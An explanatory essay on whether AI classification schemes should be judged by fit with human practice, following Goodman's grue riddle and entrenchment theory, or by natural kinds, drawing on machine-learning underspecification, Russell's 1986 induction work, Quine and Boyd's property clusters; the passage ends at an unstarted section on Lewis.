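# Whether AI category systems should be judged by human practice or by natural kinds

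## The question and the riddle behind it

A category system is a set of classes into which an AI system sorts things. People may specify the classes, as when a hospital buys software that assigns patients to a fixed list of diagnoses, or the system may learn them from data. Either way, one can ask whether the classes are the right ones. Philosophers have given two main answers. One is that categories are right when they are part of how people actually classify things and make predictions about them. The other is that the world has divisions that don't depend on what people do, and good categories follow them. The disagreement is far older than computing, but its modern form owes much to a puzzle about emeralds that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) published in the middle of the twentieth century. The situation in the puzzle is fairly close to that of a machine-learning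 system.

### How categories get into an AI system

In the most familiar route, somebody draws up a list of labels, people attach a label to each example, and engineers train a model on the result. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image recognition, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, frog and truck. Training on labelled examples is called supervised learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe its goal as a predictor, a function that takes an input such as an image or text and returns a label.

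Ontologies are an older way to give a program categories. In computing, an ontology is a written scheme of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. The editors of a medical ontology might enter viral pneumonia as a kind of pneumonia and pneumonia as a kind of lung disease. A program that finds "viral pneumonia" in a patient's record can then infer that the patient has a lung disease. The program doesn't learn any of these classes or links, because experts wrote them all.

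In unsupervised learning, a system has to find groupings in data that has no labels. Large language models come close to this. They train by predicting text (specialists often say "self-supervised", since the text itself supplies the right answers), and nobody gives them a list of concepts. Groupings still form in the model's representations, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to encode inputs, with similar inputs lying close together. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) covers experiments on thousands of object concepts and concludes that the models' representations combine something like definitions with degrees of similarity, as human concepts do.

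Networks trained on labels also form representations, so there is no sharp line between categories that people write and categories that machines learn. The labels in CIFAR-10 determine which training photographs count as cats, but the network has to arrive at some rule for new photographs that the labels don't specify.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

Goodman set out his puzzle in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture published in 1955 in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. David Hume had pointed out in the eighteenth century that such reasoning is never logically conclusive, because what has happened places no logical restriction on what will happen. Goodman accepted this and asked why finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us reason to think that other pieces will, while finding that one man in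 a lecture room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the other men there are.

Under a simple rule of inference, if every examined A has been P, we should expect the next A to be P. Suppose gemmologists examine a hundred emeralds before some time *t*, say midnight at the end of 2030, and all of them are green. By the rule, we should expect the next emerald to be green. Goodman then introduces the word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue.

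All hundred emeralds were examined before *t* and were green, so all are grue. The same observations therefore give "All emeralds are grue" a hundred instances and no exceptions. By the same rule, the next emerald will be grue. But if it is dug up in January 2031, nobody will have examined it before *t*, so it can be grue only if it is blue. The same rule and observations lead to two predictions, green and blue, which cannot both be true.

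On Goodman's definition, a green emerald that a miner digs up and examines in 2029 is permanently grue, and it can stay green forever. The conflict concerns only stones that nobody has looked at yet. Short retellings sometimes define grue as "green before *t* or blue after it", which wrongly suggests that stones turn blue at midnight.

Any other colour would work as well as blue. If red replaces blue in the definition of "grue", the same hundred stones support the prediction that the next emerald will be red. Goodman also changes the class of objects, defining an "emerose" as an emerald examined before *t* or a rose examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been grue, so a hundred green emeralds support the prediction that roses will be blue. In a category system, then, the class one generalises over ("emerald") needs defending as much as the property one predicts ("green").

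Everyone, including Goodman, agrees that green is the sensible prediction. He called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that their observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Grue" is not projectible, and the riddle is to explain why. Scorzato (2025) writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no solution has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman posed the riddle.

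The obvious complaint is that "grue" is rigged, because its definition mentions a time and that of "green" does not. Along these lines, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tentatively suggested that predicates are projectible if they are purely qualitative, meaning they don't refer to particular times, places or objects. Goodman replied with a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the colours. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Everything green or blue then falls into one of four cases.

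| Did anyone examine it before *t*? | Word in the familiar language | Word in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | green | grue |
| Yes | blue | bleen |
| No | green | bleen |
| No | blue | grue |

Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen". A thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is bleen and nobody does. The two definitions have the same form, and someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would think "green" was the contrived word. Whether a predicate mentions time depends on the vocabulary one starts from, so an argument against "grue" that starts from "green" assumes its conclusion.

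Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, gave a better version of the complaint. People can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but they can't tell whether it is grue without knowing whether *t* has passed. The translation in the table does not remove this difference in how people test the two words. However, the difference does not explain why words that people can test without knowing the date should be the ones that predict well.

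Simplicity does not obviously help either. Goodman's answer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), is that what counts as "simple" depends on the language. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than its rival to us, but speakers of the other language would have to express "green" as "grue until *t*, bleen afterwards". Scorzato gives an extreme case in which all the laws of a theory are packed into one newly invented quantity, Ξ, so that the theory becomes the single hypothesis Ξ = 0, however wild its contents. He thinks the solution lies in measurement, since there is no guarantee that anyone could measure such a quantity directly, with an ordinary error bar. Aaronson remarks that people who choose basic concepts that don't fit the world's structure should expect clumsy descriptions and failed predictions.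 He may be right, but this assumes that the world has a structure that some concepts fit better than others.

### The same trouble in a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, and its training data correspond to the hundred emeralds. *Limitations*, a section of artint.info's online AI textbook, uses a counting argument to show that such data don't settle how to classify new inputs. If each input consists of ten yes-or-no features, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible inputs. A rule assigns yes or no to each of them. A hundred different training examples fix a hundred of these assignments and leave 924 open, so 2<sup>924</sup> rules fit the training data perfectly. For any input outside the training set, exactly half of those rules give yes and half give no.

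So nobody can learn from data alone. A learner also needs what machine learning researchers call a bias. Gordon and DesJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any ground for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the instances. A preference for "green" over "grue" is a bias in this sense, and the learner must have it before drawing any conclusions from the data. The chapter *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* goes further and argues that the "no-free-lunch" theorems of machine learning are Goodman's riddle in mathematical form.

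Practitioners usually test a finished model on labelled examples held back from training, but this test cannot distinguish green from grue. The held-back emeralds were also examined before *t*, so a "green" classifier and a "grue" classifier both score 100 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in working systems. They retrained production-grade software for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices. The resulting predictors did about equally well on held-out data. But when the team ran stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs such as images with added noise, the predictors differed from one another in every application instead of all getting worse together. The team calls a training process that leaves the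 outcome open in this way "underspecified".

They distinguish this from a better-known failure, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink did help predict the labels in the training data, so good training would lead any network to use it. In the case of green and grue, the observations favour neither.

More recently, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small image networks on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pool had the same design and training photographs, and differed only by chance in their starting weights, the order of the examples, or which units were temporarily switched off during training. Average accuracy was about 86 or 87 per cent. For up to about half of the test photographs, at least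 two networks with accuracy within three percentage points of the best in their pool chose different classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the share was typically below 20 per cent.

The figure of one half sounds worse than it is, because only one network in a pool of up to a hundred has to disagree for a photograph to count as ambiguous. Two networks that are each right 86 per cent of the time can differ on at most 28 per cent of photographs, since at least one is wrong wherever they differ. CIFAR-10 also has labels for its test photographs, so we can look up the right answer, which we cannot yet do for the emerald of 2031.

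The network's design and the details of its training decide what the data leave open, and engineers often chose those details for convenience. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that deep networks respond to features of images that people cannot make sense of, a complication Goodman did not have to face. These features leave the networks open to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that change the network's answer. Such a feature may be as foreign to people as grue is and still predict well.

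### Two standards and what an engineer would check

Under the standard of fit with practice, a category is right because it belongs to the way people classify and predict, which changes over time. "Green" meets this standard because people have long used it to sort things and make predictions, while "grue" has no such record. Goodman calls the standing a predicate gains through such use "entrenchment".

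Under the rival standard, a good category is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold, whose instances share an atomic structure, with "footwear under $100", which reflects human interests. "Grue" fails this standard because it groups green stones with blue ones according to when someone observed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists the tests that philosophers have proposed. Members of a kind should share properties, and what one learns from some members should apply to others. Neither test is enough by itself. White things, for example, share a property but do not form a kind. One stricter proposal is that kinds must not blend smoothly into one another. The chemical elements meet this requirement, since no atom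 can have a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18. Some philosophers, known as conventionalists, reject the idea of natural kinds and regard a botanist's classes as no more natural than a cook's.

Suppose a team is building a system to identify gemstones from photographs, and its members disagree about the class "jade". The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, though many people think jade is a single mineral. An engineer who judges by fit with practice would ask whether jewellers, carvers and buyers apply the word to the same stones, what they expect of a stone they call jade, and whether their habits are changing. If they treat the two minerals as one material, that counts in favour of a single class. Goodman compares this work to defining "tree". The definition has to cover what people call trees and leave out what they refuse to call trees, and it can then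 settle cases that usage leaves open. It may even depart from usage where that is convenient or theoretically useful, as when a definition of "fish" excludes whales.

An engineer who judges by natural kinds would send some stones to a laboratory, including some from mines not represented in the training photographs. The laboratory would test properties that were not used in the sorting, such as density and chemical composition. The engineer would want to know whether what is true of some stones in the class is true of the rest, and whether anything explains why the properties go together. Jadeite and nephrite differ in composition and crystal structure, so this engineer would split the class even if every dealer objected.

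Both engineers could use stress tests, though they might disagree on how to score them. In one common type, the tester alters an input in a way that shouldn't affect the label and checks whether the label changes. Someone first has to decide which alterations shouldn't affect it. If a pale piece of jadeite is dyed deep green, a mineralogist will still call it jadeite, but the jewellery trade will class it separately from untreated stone.

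## Goodman's argument that practice makes categories right

Goodman wanted a rule that separates the predictions we accept from the ones we reject. He did not claim to know what colour the emerald of 2031 will be, and he thought such a rule could be judged only by how well it fits the predictions people actually make. His argument starts from deductive logic, where the relation between rules and practice is easier to see.

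### How rules and inferences correct each other

Someone who reasons that all whales are mammals, that the animal on the beach is a whale, and therefore that it is a mammal can defend the inference by citing a rule of logic, but it is harder to say what justifies the rule. Some philosophers appeal to self-evident axioms and others to the nature of the human mind. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman argues instead that a rule of logic is valid if it agrees with the deductions that people make and accept. People change a rule when it leads to a conclusion that nobody will accept, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman concedes that this looks circular. He thinks the circle does no harm, because people can use rules and inferences to correct each other, and that neither needs any justification beyond the resulting agreement.

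He says the same of induction. A gambler who has seen black come up six times in a row may feel sure that red is due. But he also firmly accepts that one spin of the wheel has no effect on the next, and once he notices the conflict, he should drop the prediction. In the grue riddle, the simple rule of inference has to change instead, because it allows the prediction of a blue emerald, which nobody accepts.

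Hume said that regularities in experience form habits, and that we predict by habit. Critics complained that he had explained why people make predictions but not what justifies them. Goodman defends Hume on this point, because he thinks the only justification is an accurate description of accepted practice. He thinks Hume's real mistake was to describe the practice too loosely, since only some regularities form habits. Goodman used his own lecture as an example. Every word his audience had heard so far had come before the final sentence, and he hoped this had not led them to expect the same of every word still to come.

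Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, distinguishes two things one might want from a solution to the riddle: a way to tell acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones, and a reason why the acceptable ones deserve acceptance. Most philosophers want the reason. Goodman thinks we can ask for nothing more than an accurate statement of which predictions we accept. His rule does not show that the next emerald will be green, but that is no objection to it, since he never thought anyone could show this.

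### The overriding rule

Goodman needed a rule that accepts "green" and rejects "grue". He based it on how the words had been used. To project a hypothesis is to adopt it after examining some of its instances and before examining the rest. Each projection further entrenches the predicates in the hypothesis.

The rule, as Dorst sets it out, first discards any hypothesis that has no positive instances, has a counterexample, or has no unexamined cases left to predict. The hypotheses that survive often conflict. Each has two predicates, the subject ("emeralds") and what it attributes to the subject ("green"). One hypothesis overrides another if one of its predicates is much better entrenched than the other hypothesis's corresponding predicate, and its remaining predicate is at least as well entrenched.

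| Test | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive instances | a hundred | the same hundred |
| Counterexamples | none | none |
| Unexamined cases left | yes | yes |
| Record of the subject term | "emerald": long | "emerald": long |
| Record of the attributed term | "green": very long | "grue": almost none |

The two hypotheses tie until the last row, where "green" wins. We should therefore expect a green emerald.

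Because the records are considered only at the end, they never outweigh a counterexample. If a miner digs up a blue emerald in 2031, "All emeralds are green" is false, however long people have used "green" to make predictions. Entrenchment also belongs to the class of things a word picks out rather than to the word itself. French speakers who have made predictions with "vert" have added to the entrenchment of the same class as English speakers who say "green". A new synonym for "green" would have the full record from its first day.

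### Which comes first, the right category or its use

Goodman (1978), in *Ways of Worldmaking*, extended the argument beyond prediction. He used "world" for what a version (a description, theory or picture) presents, and he held that nobody can compare a version with the world as it is apart from all versions. Whether the Sun moves depends on a frame of reference, and no answer is independent of every frame. He thought the same of kinds. Whether today's experiment repeats yesterday's depends on which features count as relevant, since the two always differ in some way. Whether emeralds have shown any regularity also depends on which classes we use to describe them.

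Goodman called the classes that matter in a given world "relevant kinds", and gave two reasons for avoiding "natural". The word fits badly with musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery, which also fall into kinds. It also suggests that some kinds have absolute priority, whereas the kinds he had in mind were habitual, traditional or "devised for a new purpose". One world can have many relevant kinds for different purposes, but it can't have both green and grue as relevant kinds for induction, because people who accepted both could not decide what to predict.

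Goodman still ruled out some sets of categories, and described his position as "a radical relativism under rigorous restraints". Roughly, a version made of statements counts as true when it does not conflict with its own principles or with beliefs that people refuse to give up, which include recent observations. Observation can therefore refute a version, but it does so through these beliefs.

In a *Partisan Review* essay, Goodman (1984) argues that a valid induction needs the right categories as well as the right formal relation between evidence and conclusion. A category is not a statement, so it can't be true or false, and its rightness must come from something other than truth. Goodman writes that rightness "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". Entrenchment, he says, results from "inertia modified by invention". People mostly go on using the categories they have, and occasionally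 someone changes them.

Goodman holds that a category is right because people adopted it, whereas a realist about categories holds that people kept using it because it was right before anyone used it. On the realist's account, emeralds have something in common that makes them green, people noticed it, and the word "green" lasted because predictions that used it came out well.

A community might have made its predictions with "grue" for centuries without finding a counterexample, because *t* has not yet come. A realist would say that these people have the wrong category and don't know it. By Goodman's rule, "grue" has the better record in that community and is the right category for its inductions. Goodman might add that we are no more able than they are to check our categories against something beyond our record of using them. He says that why some categories became entrenched rather than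 others "does not matter here", but for the realist this is the most important question.

### Applying the standard to an AI system

Goodman's rule of fit with practice leaves several things open for an engineer who applies it to software, beginning with whose practice counts. Goodman has in mind the record of a whole linguistic community, but the gemstone team that disagreed about "jade" will find that dealers and mineralogists in the same community use different classes. A dealer who has sold jadeite and nephrite carvings under one name uses that name to predict what the next carving will fetch. A mineralogist who wants to predict a stone's density has to keep the two minerals apart. Since *Ways of Worldmaking* allows different kinds for different purposes, both groups can be right. The team should therefore decide which predictions the software is for and study the people who already make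 them.

Many teams would instead pay strangers to label photographs. This produces plenty of judgements but weak evidence of entrenchment, because the labellers make no predictions from the labels and so never see one fail. On Goodman's account, a dealer's buying decisions over twenty years are stronger evidence than an afternoon of labelling.

The engineer must also decide how far back to look. For centuries people called whales fish, and a simple count of past uses might have kept them classified as fish long after zoologists had reclassified them. Goodman sides with the zoologists, so he can't have wanted a simple count. Part of the correction comes from the first stage of his rule. If whales are fish, then "All fish breathe through gills" has counterexamples and is eliminated before anyone consults the record of past uses. The rest has to come from what he calls invention. He gives no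 formula for how quickly old uses should count for less, so a team that prefers the last five years of labels to the last fifty can't base that choice on his theory.

Practice also keeps changing after training ends. A model trained on labels up to a certain date reflects practice up to that date, but the meanings of ordinary words such as "notebook" continue to change. To meet the standard, the team would have to keep collecting fresh judgements and correct the model when they shift. The software may also influence the practice it is judged by, a complication Goodman had no reason to consider. If dealers come to rely on it, it may soon sort more stones in a month than all the dealers together sort in a year. If its outputs count as practice, the software will help to make its own categories right simply by running. A team that wants to follow human practice would need to keep those outputs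 out of the record, which becomes hard once people start copying them.

### Whether the record is an accident

Dorst reports a common complaint that a history of use is too much a matter of chance to support a logic of induction. Goodman himself describes our use of some predicates and not others as "chance choices sanctified by habit". If psychologists discovered that the human mind favours certain predicates, or if natural selection determined which ones we use, as the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed, Goodman thinks this would at most explain how the record of use began, and that the record would still be what separates "green" from "grue".

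Goodman also argued, more aggressively, that rival tests depend on habit too. In 1960 the philosophers Barker and Achinstein proposed that a painter can represent green with a single pigment but needs two for grue, one for each side of the date. Goodman answered that the painter could use black and white cross-hatching to stand for grue, which would be odd only by the standard of our customs. The test works if we restrict painters to customary methods, but then it relies on custom to distinguish green from grue.

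Dorst extends this reply to a 1975 argument by the philosopher Jackson, who held that the examined emeralds would still have been green, but not grue, if nobody had examined them before *t*. To judge this claim, we imagine that nobody examined the stones in time and keep everything else as similar as possible to the real situation. Someone brought up with "grue" would have a different idea of which situation is most similar, so Jackson's test also depends on custom.

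Dorst then tries the crudest test he can think of, a written list of all the projectible predicates. Goodman could say that even this list relies on custom, since "green" must have its customary meaning in it. Dorst is not sure that Goodman would go this far, and he sympathizes somewhat with readers who find it extreme. I think the difficulty is that the statement that water boils at 100 degrees depends on a custom about the word "degree", but the boiling of water does not depend on any custom. Goodman's reply shows that nobody can state a test for good categories without relying on inherited language, but it doesn't follow that what the test picks out depends on inheritance.

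### New terms and bags of marbles

Goodman's rule favours old predicates, but it leaves some room for new scientific terms such as "electron", which had no history of projection when physicists introduced it. Predicates' records of past projection matter only when hypotheses conflict, so the rule doesn't count against a new predicate with no well-entrenched rival. Goodman also allows new predicates to inherit standing from older ones, and an example with marbles shows how.

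Suppose someone empties twenty bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each bag holds a single colour. Eight bags are all red, seven all blue and five all white. She then draws one blue marble from bag 21. She will reasonably expect the rest of that bag to be blue, although nobody has ever made a prediction with the predicate "marble in bag 21".

Goodman explains this with what he calls parent predicates, which apply to whole classes of things. "Bagful of marbles from this stack" applies to the class of marbles in bag 21, so it is a parent of "marble in bag 21". "Uniform in colour" applies to the class of blue things, so it is a parent of "blue". A predicate inherits some entrenchment from its parents, and people have made many predictions about bagfuls and things of uniform colour.

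Joining the two parents gives "Every bagful of marbles from this stack is uniform in colour". Goodman calls this an overhypothesis of "All the marbles in bag 21 are blue". The twenty emptied bags support it before any marble is drawn from bag 21. If it is true, the one blue marble from bag 21 settles the colour of all the others. We can't be certain of it, since bag 21 might be the first mixed bag, but it explains why one marble is such strong evidence here. Had the first twenty bags been mixed, a single blue marble would have been very weak evidence about the rest of its bag.

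Chemists are in the same position when they prepare a new alloy. If one piece conducts electricity, they expect other pieces to conduct too, because they accept that every class of things made of the same material is uniform in conductivity. Iron conducts and rubber doesn't, but each is uniform. Goodman had considered this general claim in *The New Riddle of Induction*, along with the rival claim that every class of things that are either all of one material or all on one desk is uniform in conductivity. Iron and rubber are instances of the rival claim too, yet nobody thinks they give any reason to expect that everything on a desk conducts if one thing does.

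So an overhypothesis has to be projectible as well, and the riddle applies to it too. Goodman's full theory can give the same answer, because people have long generalised about materials and never about "material or desk". Inherited entrenchment therefore lets new terms in, but only through their connection to old ones. It would give little help to a science whose basic terms had no well-entrenched parent terms.

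### Reading the record

An engineer who counted how often a word occurs in a large body of text would be measuring familiarity, which Goodman expressly distinguished from entrenchment. Entrenchment is supposed to depend only on uses that project, such as "the next emerald will be green", and not on descriptions of things already seen, such as "the car is green", though Dorst notes that Goodman admitted the distinction was inexact. The rule also sets no threshold for how large a difference in records one hypothesis needs to override another. This hardly matters for "green" and "grue", but it would matter a good deal for "jade" and "jadeite", because both have real histories.

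Scorzato similarly complains that accounts of science that rest on the scientific community's judgement leave the assumptions behind that judgement hidden and can't help decide controversial cases. Goodman partly escapes this complaint because he names the assumption he relies on. But his rule favours neither side when experts are split into two camps with comparable records, which is when a team designing a set of labels most needs advice.

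Dorst's own objection is more basic. Goodman says that entrenchment belongs to classes, so to apply his rule we must know which class people have been projecting when they said "green". Everything that anyone has examined and called green so far is also grue, so people could have been using the word for either the class of green things or the class of grue things. If they had been using it for grue things, grue would be the entrenched class, and Goodman's rule would tell us to expect a blue emerald.

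Parents who teach the word "green" by pointing at grass and Christmas trees don't settle whether it means green or grue, since those things are also grue. Dorst compares this with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, in which a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit "quus" as well as "plus", so they don't show whether 68 "plus" 57 should be 125 or 5. Dorst concludes that if we accept Goodman's way of arguing, facts about which classes are entrenched are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature.

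Joseph Ullian, who defended the entrenchment theory alongside Goodman, took it as a brute fact that people can learn general words from a few examples, and thought any explanation of this would have to use general words itself. That seems reasonable, but it changes the standard, because practice must then include how people would apply a word to new cases as well as how they have already applied it. An engineer can learn something about this by asking people about invented cases. If asked about a green-looking stone that nobody examines until 2031, most people will surely call it green. That answer isn't in the training labels, so a system that learns only from past labels lacks part of the practice it is supposed to match.

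### Habit without success

*On natural and relevant kinds* (2020), by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, explains why he refuses to adopt Goodman's phrase "relevant kind" for his own view. He describes three situations. In the first, we can divide things up in almost any way and still give a good account of them. In the second, we inherit or impose a scheme that makes a good account hard or impossible. In the third, our scheme works where a substantially different one would have failed. Magnus keeps the term "natural kind" for categories in the third situation. These can include types of machinery, since he contrasts "natural" with "merely conventional" and not with "artificial". As he reads Goodman, any traditional category is a relevant kind for as long as the tradition lasts, and he thinks habit alone should not be enough.

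The inherited scheme that gets in the way is the awkward case for Goodman. His rule offers some protection, because if traders predict that all jade has the same density, someone with a balance will find counterexamples and the hypothesis will be rejected. But the category "jade" will remain. As Dorst states the theory, a predicate gains standing from use and loses none when a prediction fails, so a category could become more entrenched with each false prediction. Goodman could reply that people will eventually lose patience and invent something better, as his word "invention" allows. They probably will, but they will do so because the old category predicted badly, which is the reason Magnus wants to build into the standard from the start.

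A machine-learning team can also test his version. They could train one model with "jade" as a single class and another with jade split into two classes, then see which better predicts properties that neither model saw in training. If the two schemes did equally well, Magnus would call the choice between them conventional, and the team could justifiably follow the dealers.

### Projectibility in an AI programme of 1986

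AI researchers faced the riddle as a practical problem. In 1986 the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* that a program that learns about the world has to coin new terms, and that without common sense it may well coin terms as absurd as "grue". In his example, a traveller meets her first Italian, who speaks Italian and is called Giuseppe. She concludes that all Italians speak Italian, but not that they are all called Giuseppe. Each generalisation has one instance and no counterexample, so the difference must come from what she already knows about countries and names.

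Russell wanted to state that background knowledge in a form a program could use. He wrote software that started from a simple rule and worked backwards, looking for more general claims that, combined with the observed instances, would logically imply the rule. The search grew quickly, from 20 possible predecessors for the starting point to about 350 for an average state at the next level. Many of the results described regularities that don't occur in the real world, and the program could not identify them, so Russell chose the promising branches himself.

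One useful form was what he called a determination. "Nationality determines language" means that any two people of the same nationality speak the same language, so a traveller who meets one Italian can infer what language the rest speak. A weaker form relies on many instances: if all the stones in a large sample of one jewel type share a colour, then all stones of that type do. Sapphires, rubies and amethysts support this. Diamonds come in several colours, but they don't refute it, because a large sample of diamonds is unlikely to be all one colour.

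Russell's weaker form also counts against "grue". If *t* is the start of 1972, every emerald examined before then was grue, but the emeralds dug up afterwards were green, so the generalisation failed. The same has happened for every such date that has passed. A program that tried out colours of this type would collect many failures, which would be evidence against the next one. Inferring from past dates to the next is another induction. Russell accepts that a system has to generalise from instances without further support at some level, and he wants to put that point off for as long as possible.

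Russell acknowledged a large debt to Goodman, and regarded an overhypothesis as essentially a determination. But he took Goodman to be systematising human practice, with a culture's past projections as the evidence, whereas his own system was to use all the evidence that logically bears on a rule, and to carry out new inductions when it needed them. In his logical translation, a predicate is entrenched if generalisations from its instances turn out to be true, so repeated use alone is not enough. He also suggested why familiar words tend to be projectible. If people acquire and keep words that help them to predict, then the survival of "green" is evidence that greenness is common and helps predict other things, such as whether a fruit is ripe. The word would have its long record of use because it already picked out a good category.

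## The argument that categories must answer to the world

Russell's suggestion about why "green" survived puts him with the realists about categories. Realists can accept Goodman's point that everyone starts from an inherited vocabulary, but they think a vocabulary can be wrong no matter how long people have used it. This view builds on the work of W. V. Quine, who started from the innate sense of similarity that people share with other animals.

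### From animal resemblance to atomic number

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) discusses the grue riddle alongside the philosopher Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of "All non-black things are non-ravens". That sentence is logically equivalent to "All ravens are black", so the leaf seems to be evidence about the colour of ravens. Quine answers that "non-black thing" and "non-raven" are no more projectible than "grue". He thinks people see this without argument because they have "an innate flair" for natural kinds.

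*Projectibility and Science* (Hatef 2024) quotes Quine's definition of a projectible predicate as one that is true of all and only the things of a kind. This definition depends on what a kind is, which Quine explains by similarity. We expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds resemble one another more than grue ones do. The sense of resemblance has to come before language. In Quine's example, reproduced in the encyclopaedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. An animal that found everything equally similar could never form a habit.

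In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that natural selection presumably produced our inborn sense of resemblance, in so far as that sense fits the world well enough to give us reasonable success in our simplest predictions. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with nourishing ones would leave few descendants. Quine adds that the inborn sense changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards of similarity that come from theory. On those standards, two things are alike to the degree that one could take the other's place in the workings of the universe.

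Hatef collects evidence that such a replacement happens. Colour mattered in early classifications of the chemical elements, but chemists now use atomic number, about which nobody has an inborn feeling. In one study, novices judged fish by body shape, while experts also considered how the fish live. Everyday judgements of similarity break rules that a theoretical measure would obey. Resemblance should be symmetric, yet people find it natural to say that an ellipse is like a circle and odd to say that a circle is like an ellipse.

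Quine thought that as a science matures, it stops needing a general notion of similarity or kind. A chemist who can compare two samples molecule by molecule, for example, does not need a separate judgement that they are alike. Quine therefore regarded natural kinds as temporary aids that the sciences eventually discard, although realists often cite him.

The appeal to evolution faces two difficulties. First, as Hatef points out, natural selection rewards survival, and a category can help an animal survive without being accurate. A monkey that flees from every striped snake does well, even if most striped snakes in its forest are harmless. Second, all of human evolution took place before *t*, when everything green that anyone examined was also grue. Ancestors who sorted by grue would have picked the same berries as ancestors who sorted by green, so natural selection could not have favoured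 either group.

Replacing inborn similarity with science raises a problem of circularity. Scientists reason by induction, so they seem to need projectible predicates before they can discover which predicates are projectible. Hatef tries to escape this circle by relying on philosophical arguments for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true. He concedes that the circle returns if those arguments depend on induction, and the best-known of them probably does, because it infers the truth of theories from their record of success. Quine accepted the circle because he didn't think philosophers had any standpoint outside science from which to justify science.

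### How a property cluster works

Similarity, even theoretical similarity, does not explain what makes the members of a kind alike. The traditional answer is an essence, a property that all and only the members have and that explains their other shared properties. Gold fits this account well. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, no other atom does, and gold's other chemical properties depend on that number.

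Species do not fit the definition of a natural kind as a group whose members share an essence. When philosophers revived essences in the 1970s, many people expected molecular biologists to find a stretch of DNA that all tigers have and nothing else has. Within twenty years they had given up that expectation, as the philosopher Ian Hacking recounts in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007). The philosopher T. E. Wilkerson kept essences but gave up the claim that species are natural kinds. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, quotes his conclusion that the real kinds in biology are often much narrower than species and may have only one member. That saves the definition but makes such kinds much less useful, since nobody can use a kind with one member to predict anything about other animals.

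The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed changing the definition instead. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he describes kinds that he calls homeostatic property clusters. Each consists of a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to do so. No single property has to be present in every member. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes that keep a body's condition steady, such as temperature regulation.

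Boyd's main example is biological species, which wolves can illustrate. Wolves typically have long legs and large feet, hunt in groups, and bear one litter a year in spring. Some wolves lack some of these properties, but a wolf that has lost a leg, lives alone, or never breeds is still a wolf. The properties go together because wolves mate with other wolves, which spreads genes through the population and keeps its members similar. Shared ancestry and the demands of catching large prey also help keep the cluster of properties together.

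The mechanism makes prediction reasonable. Suppose a vet tests forty wolves from different packs and all of them react badly to a certain drug. She can expect the same of the next wolf, because the interbreeding that spread the familiar properties would also have spread whatever causes the reaction. She has no such reason to expect it of the next grey animal, since nothing keeps the properties of grey animals together. Hatef gives the example of the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who studied only nine types of organism before concluding that DNA always contains equal amounts of two of its components, cytosine and guanine. Goodman would say that Chargaff relied on an overhypothesis, that DNA is uniform in this respect. A realist would add that the overhypothesis is true because of how the two components pair up inside the molecule.

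Boyd also insists that people discover which properties and mechanisms belong to a kind rather than settling it by agreement. Biologists could find, for example, that group hunting matters less to being a wolf than they had thought.

Some animals have only part of the cluster. Wolves and coyotes have interbred in eastern North America, and biologists disagree about whether certain populations are wolves. On Boyd's account, there may be no correct answer, and this is not a defect in the category. New species form through populations that are intermediate between the old species and the new one, so evolutionary theory predicts blurred borders. A program that can only output "wolf" or "coyote" hides the process that produces species. Reporting mixed ancestry would make its answer more accurate, though less tidy.

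### Lewis's elite classes

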